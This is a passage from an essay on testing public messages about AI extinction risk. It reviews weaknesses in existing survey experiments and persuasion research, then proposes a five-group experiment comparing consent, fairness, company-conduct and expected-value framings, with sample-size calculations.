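The FrameWorks study has the same problem. Its fairness, rights and justice messages all include a complaint about profit that its message about society's responsibility lacks. If those three had all beaten the responsibility message, that complaint might have been the reason.

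A probability message also sounds technical. When the expert text with its 5% figure did worst in the AI Impacts survey, some readers may have thought 5% was tolerable, and others may have lost interest when they saw a percentage. Asking readers whether they would put their family on a plane if one flight in twenty crashed avoids the percentage, but it also introduces family and a choice about whether to board, which brings the message closer to a consent argument.

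A jobs message describes a nearer harm than an extinction message, and one that people find more familiar and easier to believe. Any of these differences could explain why a jobs message ranks higher. A researcher could separate the subject from the date by testing a message about job losses in 2060 against one about extinction in 2030. If the extinction message still ranked lower, distance in time would be a poor explanation.

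### Weaknesses that many of the studies share

Demand effects are hardest to rule out when the comparison group reads nothing. In the FrameWorks experiments, people who got a message had to keep it on screen for at least 30 seconds, and several messages ended with a call for corporate accountability. Everyone then answered a question about letting citizens sue AI companies. People who had read one of those messages could guess which answer the researchers hoped for, while the comparison group had no such hint. Guessing matters less when researchers compare two messages with the same request, because both groups get a similar hint.

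FrameWorks recruited through Dynata, whose panel members sign up to take surveys and earn points for things like airline miles. Several other AI studies also used opt-in panels. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair among participants, but people who would never join a panel may react differently, and quotas for age, income and party don't fix that. A survey can also keep people on a message for 30 seconds before letting them continue, which a campaign leaflet can't do.

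Most of these studies also can't show whether an effect lasts. In Wilson's pilot, the AI Impacts survey and the FrameWorks experiments, people answered soon after reading. A consent message might make people angry for ten minutes and have no effect a month later. An argument that sounds strange at first might do better once people have thought about it, as the long-term message in Diffusion's British test did within a single survey.

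Timing affects rankings too. Trippenbach and colleagues note that their survey ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. Weapons of mass destruction might have ranked higher if the survey had run a week later. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns more generally that polling results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

Participants in message tests rarely hear the other side's arguments. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a meta-analysis, found that evidence a policy doesn't work lowers support about as much as evidence it works raises it. The studies it covers can't show what happens when several messages compete, as they do in a real campaign.

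Engagious tested an opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, so the script was an easy test for safety messages. Some of the conservative men raised a stronger objection, that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so a safety message might still overcome the objection, but a direct test should include it.

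Finally, several of the organisations running these tests have a stake in the result. Campaign groups want support for their policies, and organisations that advise on wording have a reason to find that wording matters. On the web page for its *UK AI Compass*, a survey made in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, Diffusion advertises language that works on both Reform and Green voters. Even without falsifying anything, a sponsor can influence the result by putting more effort into writing the message it hopes will win.

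### What research on other message tests suggests

Rankings and ratings are easy to collect, but they poorly predict which message will persuade. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings of persuasiveness and measurements of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

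People who call a message persuasive are more likely to change their attitudes or behaviour. Defenders of ratings cite this link, but it doesn't help anyone choose between messages. People who dislike AI companies may rate both a consent message and a fairness message highly, and may also sign whatever petition follows. People who gave higher ratings would then be more likely to sign, even if the lower-rated message collected more signatures.

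*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in two pretests rated several short messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. Four messages went on to an experiment, and all four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did. But across three studies, none of them consistently beat the standard message. One that appealed to reciprocity did better at first, but not about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions.

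Someone campaigning on AI risk could easily make the same mistake, because a consent message that works better than no message may work no better than a plain statement of the danger.

The choice of message also tends to matter less than campaigners expect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, with 280,591 participants. The median advantage of the better option was a correlation (*r*) of about 0.10, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. They also calculated a *prediction interval* for each choice, which is the range where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. Some of the 30 choices are relevant to extinction messages:

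| Design choice | Average advantage (*r*) | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger threat appeal | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| A more severe threat | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Statistics instead of a story | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| An identifiable victim | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Showing that the recommended response works | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| More evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

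For 28 of the 30 choices, the range included zero, so the option that wins on average could lose next time. Stronger threats have one of the widest ranges. Making an extinction warning more frightening would be expected to produce a small gain on average, but it could also produce a loss. Explaining how a law would stop the company looks more promising, though that could fail too.

None of the 30 choices was between moral reasons, and the results might differ for choices that were. Small differences between messages also don't mean that the messages were weak, since two very effective messages can perform equally well.

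O'Keefe and Hoeken generally didn't find bigger differences when they narrowed the results to one kind of audience or message, so campaigners may not gain much more by, for example, using consent arguments with conservatives and fairness arguments with liberals. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies for this check. The median advantage was 0.07.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help much in predicting which messages will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and ordinary people did just as well, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

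Other evidence is more favorable to experts. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did, although every group overestimated the effects. In the AI Impacts study, the arguments that the writers considered worst also did roughly worst with the public, although the argument from expert opinion did even worse.

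Hewitt and colleagues had the best data on real campaigns. Swayable, a company that tests ads, gave them its complete archive of 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 American elections, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, campaigns could not leave out ads that tested badly.

On average, one advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 in the presidential race. Individual advertisements were commonly 50% more or 50% less effective than the average. Yet features such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or an ordinary person as the speaker did not reliably predict which ones did well. Of 39 comparisons, only one, on how "pushy" the advertisement was, gave a significant result in the same direction in more than one type of election without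 a conflicting result elsewhere.

A moral frame is a feature of a message, like tone and emotion. If its effect varies as theirs does, a consent message could do better than other messages one year and worse the next. But views on AI are probably less fixed than views on Donald Trump, so messages about AI may have larger effects.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a campaign should often spend more than 10% of its media budget on experiments. Several of them worked at Swayable, which sells such experiments, but their agreement let them publish whatever they found.

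Effects in surveys are also much larger than effects in real life. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a conversion factor of about 100, so an effect of 1.5 points in a survey would become about 0.015 points in the field. The exact factor won't carry over to AI, but multiplying a survey result by the number of people who scroll past a post would still overstate the post's effect.

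### The proposed experiment

A direct test could give every participant the background from the earlier four-message example, in which a company builds a superintelligent system with a 5% chance of killing everyone and holds no public vote, and add that the estimate comes from independent scientists and covers the next ten years. Each participant would then read one of four short messages, all from the same source and all ending with the same request for a law to pause the project. A pause is a reasonable remedy for all four complaints, whereas a public vote would suit the consent message and a profit-sharing scheme would suit the fairness message.

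Only the central sentence would change:

| Moral reason | Sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Consent | The company never asked you or your family. |
| Fairness | You and your family share the danger, but only the company's owners share the profits. |
| Company conduct | The company knows the danger to you and your family and is pressing ahead anyway. |
| Expected value | The company's project could kill you, your family and everyone else, so even a small chance is too much. |

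All four messages name the company and mention the family, so neither detail can explain a difference between them. The expected-value sentence contains no number, so that the effect of the arithmetic can be tested separately. A random half of the participants in every group would also read that a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is as bad as 400 million deaths. If this sentence lowered support in every group, the arithmetic would be the problem. If it raised support only for the expected-value message, the number would help only when combined with the expected-value reason.

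The other half would read a sentence of the same length repeating that everyone could die, so that length does not affect the comparison. FrameWorks tested a vision of a better future, a criticism of the present, and a message combining the two, but the combined message was about twice as long as the others.

A fifth group would read the background, either the filler or the arithmetic, and the request, but no moral reason. Comparing the other groups with this one would show what the moral reason adds to the facts. A drawback of giving everyone the same facts is that this effect might be small, because people who learn that there was no vote may think of the consent argument themselves.

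Each moral reason would need many versions, perhaps 20. With only one version of each, the consent text might win just because it was better worded. Argyle et al. (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to produce variations of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, for experiments on immigration and schools. Using one model could give all 20 versions the same quirks, so supporters of each moral reason should write some of them. That would also limit a sponsor's ability to favour one side. Somebody neutral should check every version for accuracy.

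Half of the participants would then read an opposing message, such as the objection about China. Everyone in that half should read the same one, even though real opponents would answer each moral reason differently. With four different replies, a message could do worse than the others just because the reply to it was better written.

Participants would report their belief in the risk, their concern and their support for the pause. They would also have a chance to act in a way that requires some sacrifice, such as giving up part of a bonus payment or spending unpaid time writing to a representative. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If that holds for AI, the attitude questions would be enough to rank the four moral reasons.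 The test would still need the chance to act, because a ranking can't show whether any of the reasons makes people act.

Several weeks later, participants would answer the main questions again in a second survey, presented as a general one on current affairs. By then, they would be less likely to remember what the researcher had wanted.

### How many people it would need

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference the test should detect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% *power*, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the formula is:

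*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of people per group and *d* is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so a *d* of 0.1 is about 5 points.

| Difference (*d*) | Percentage points, near 50% support | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | About 390 |
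| 0.1 | 5 | About 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | About 6,280 |
| 0.03 | 1.5 | About 17,400 |

The top row roughly matches the median advantage in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, and the bottom row roughly matches the largest typical variation between advertisements in Hewitt and colleagues' archive. A difference of 0.1, which falls between the two, is a sensible target, and 0.05 would be safer.

The five groups would need 7,850 people in total at 1,570 per group, or 31,400 at 6,280 per group. If participants were paid $2.50 each, as in a FrameWorks pilot survey, payments for the main survey would total roughly $20,000 or $79,000. Adding the arithmetic and the opposing message doesn't require more people for the main comparison, because each is split evenly across the groups. But testing whether the arithmetic helps one moral reason by 0.1 more than another would take about 3,140 people for each of the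 eight combinations, or about 25,000 in all.

These figures assume the researcher tests only one comparison. Comparing each of four moral reasons with the others takes six tests, and a standard correction for running all six raises the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.1 from 1,570 to about 2,420 per group.

They also leave out differences between versions of the same message. Suppose a typical version is 0.05 standard deviations better or worse than the average for its moral reason. With one version per reason, a test with 1,570 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between reasons, and adding people would not remove the error from relying on a single version. With 20 versions per reason, a test of the same size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.11.

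The follow-up requires the most participants. If 60% of participants return and the difference has faded from 0.1 to 0.05, the researcher needs 6,280 people to return in each group and so has to recruit nearly 10,500 per group. Asking everyone the main questions a week before the experiment and adjusting for their answers would cut the required sample roughly in half, if those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones.
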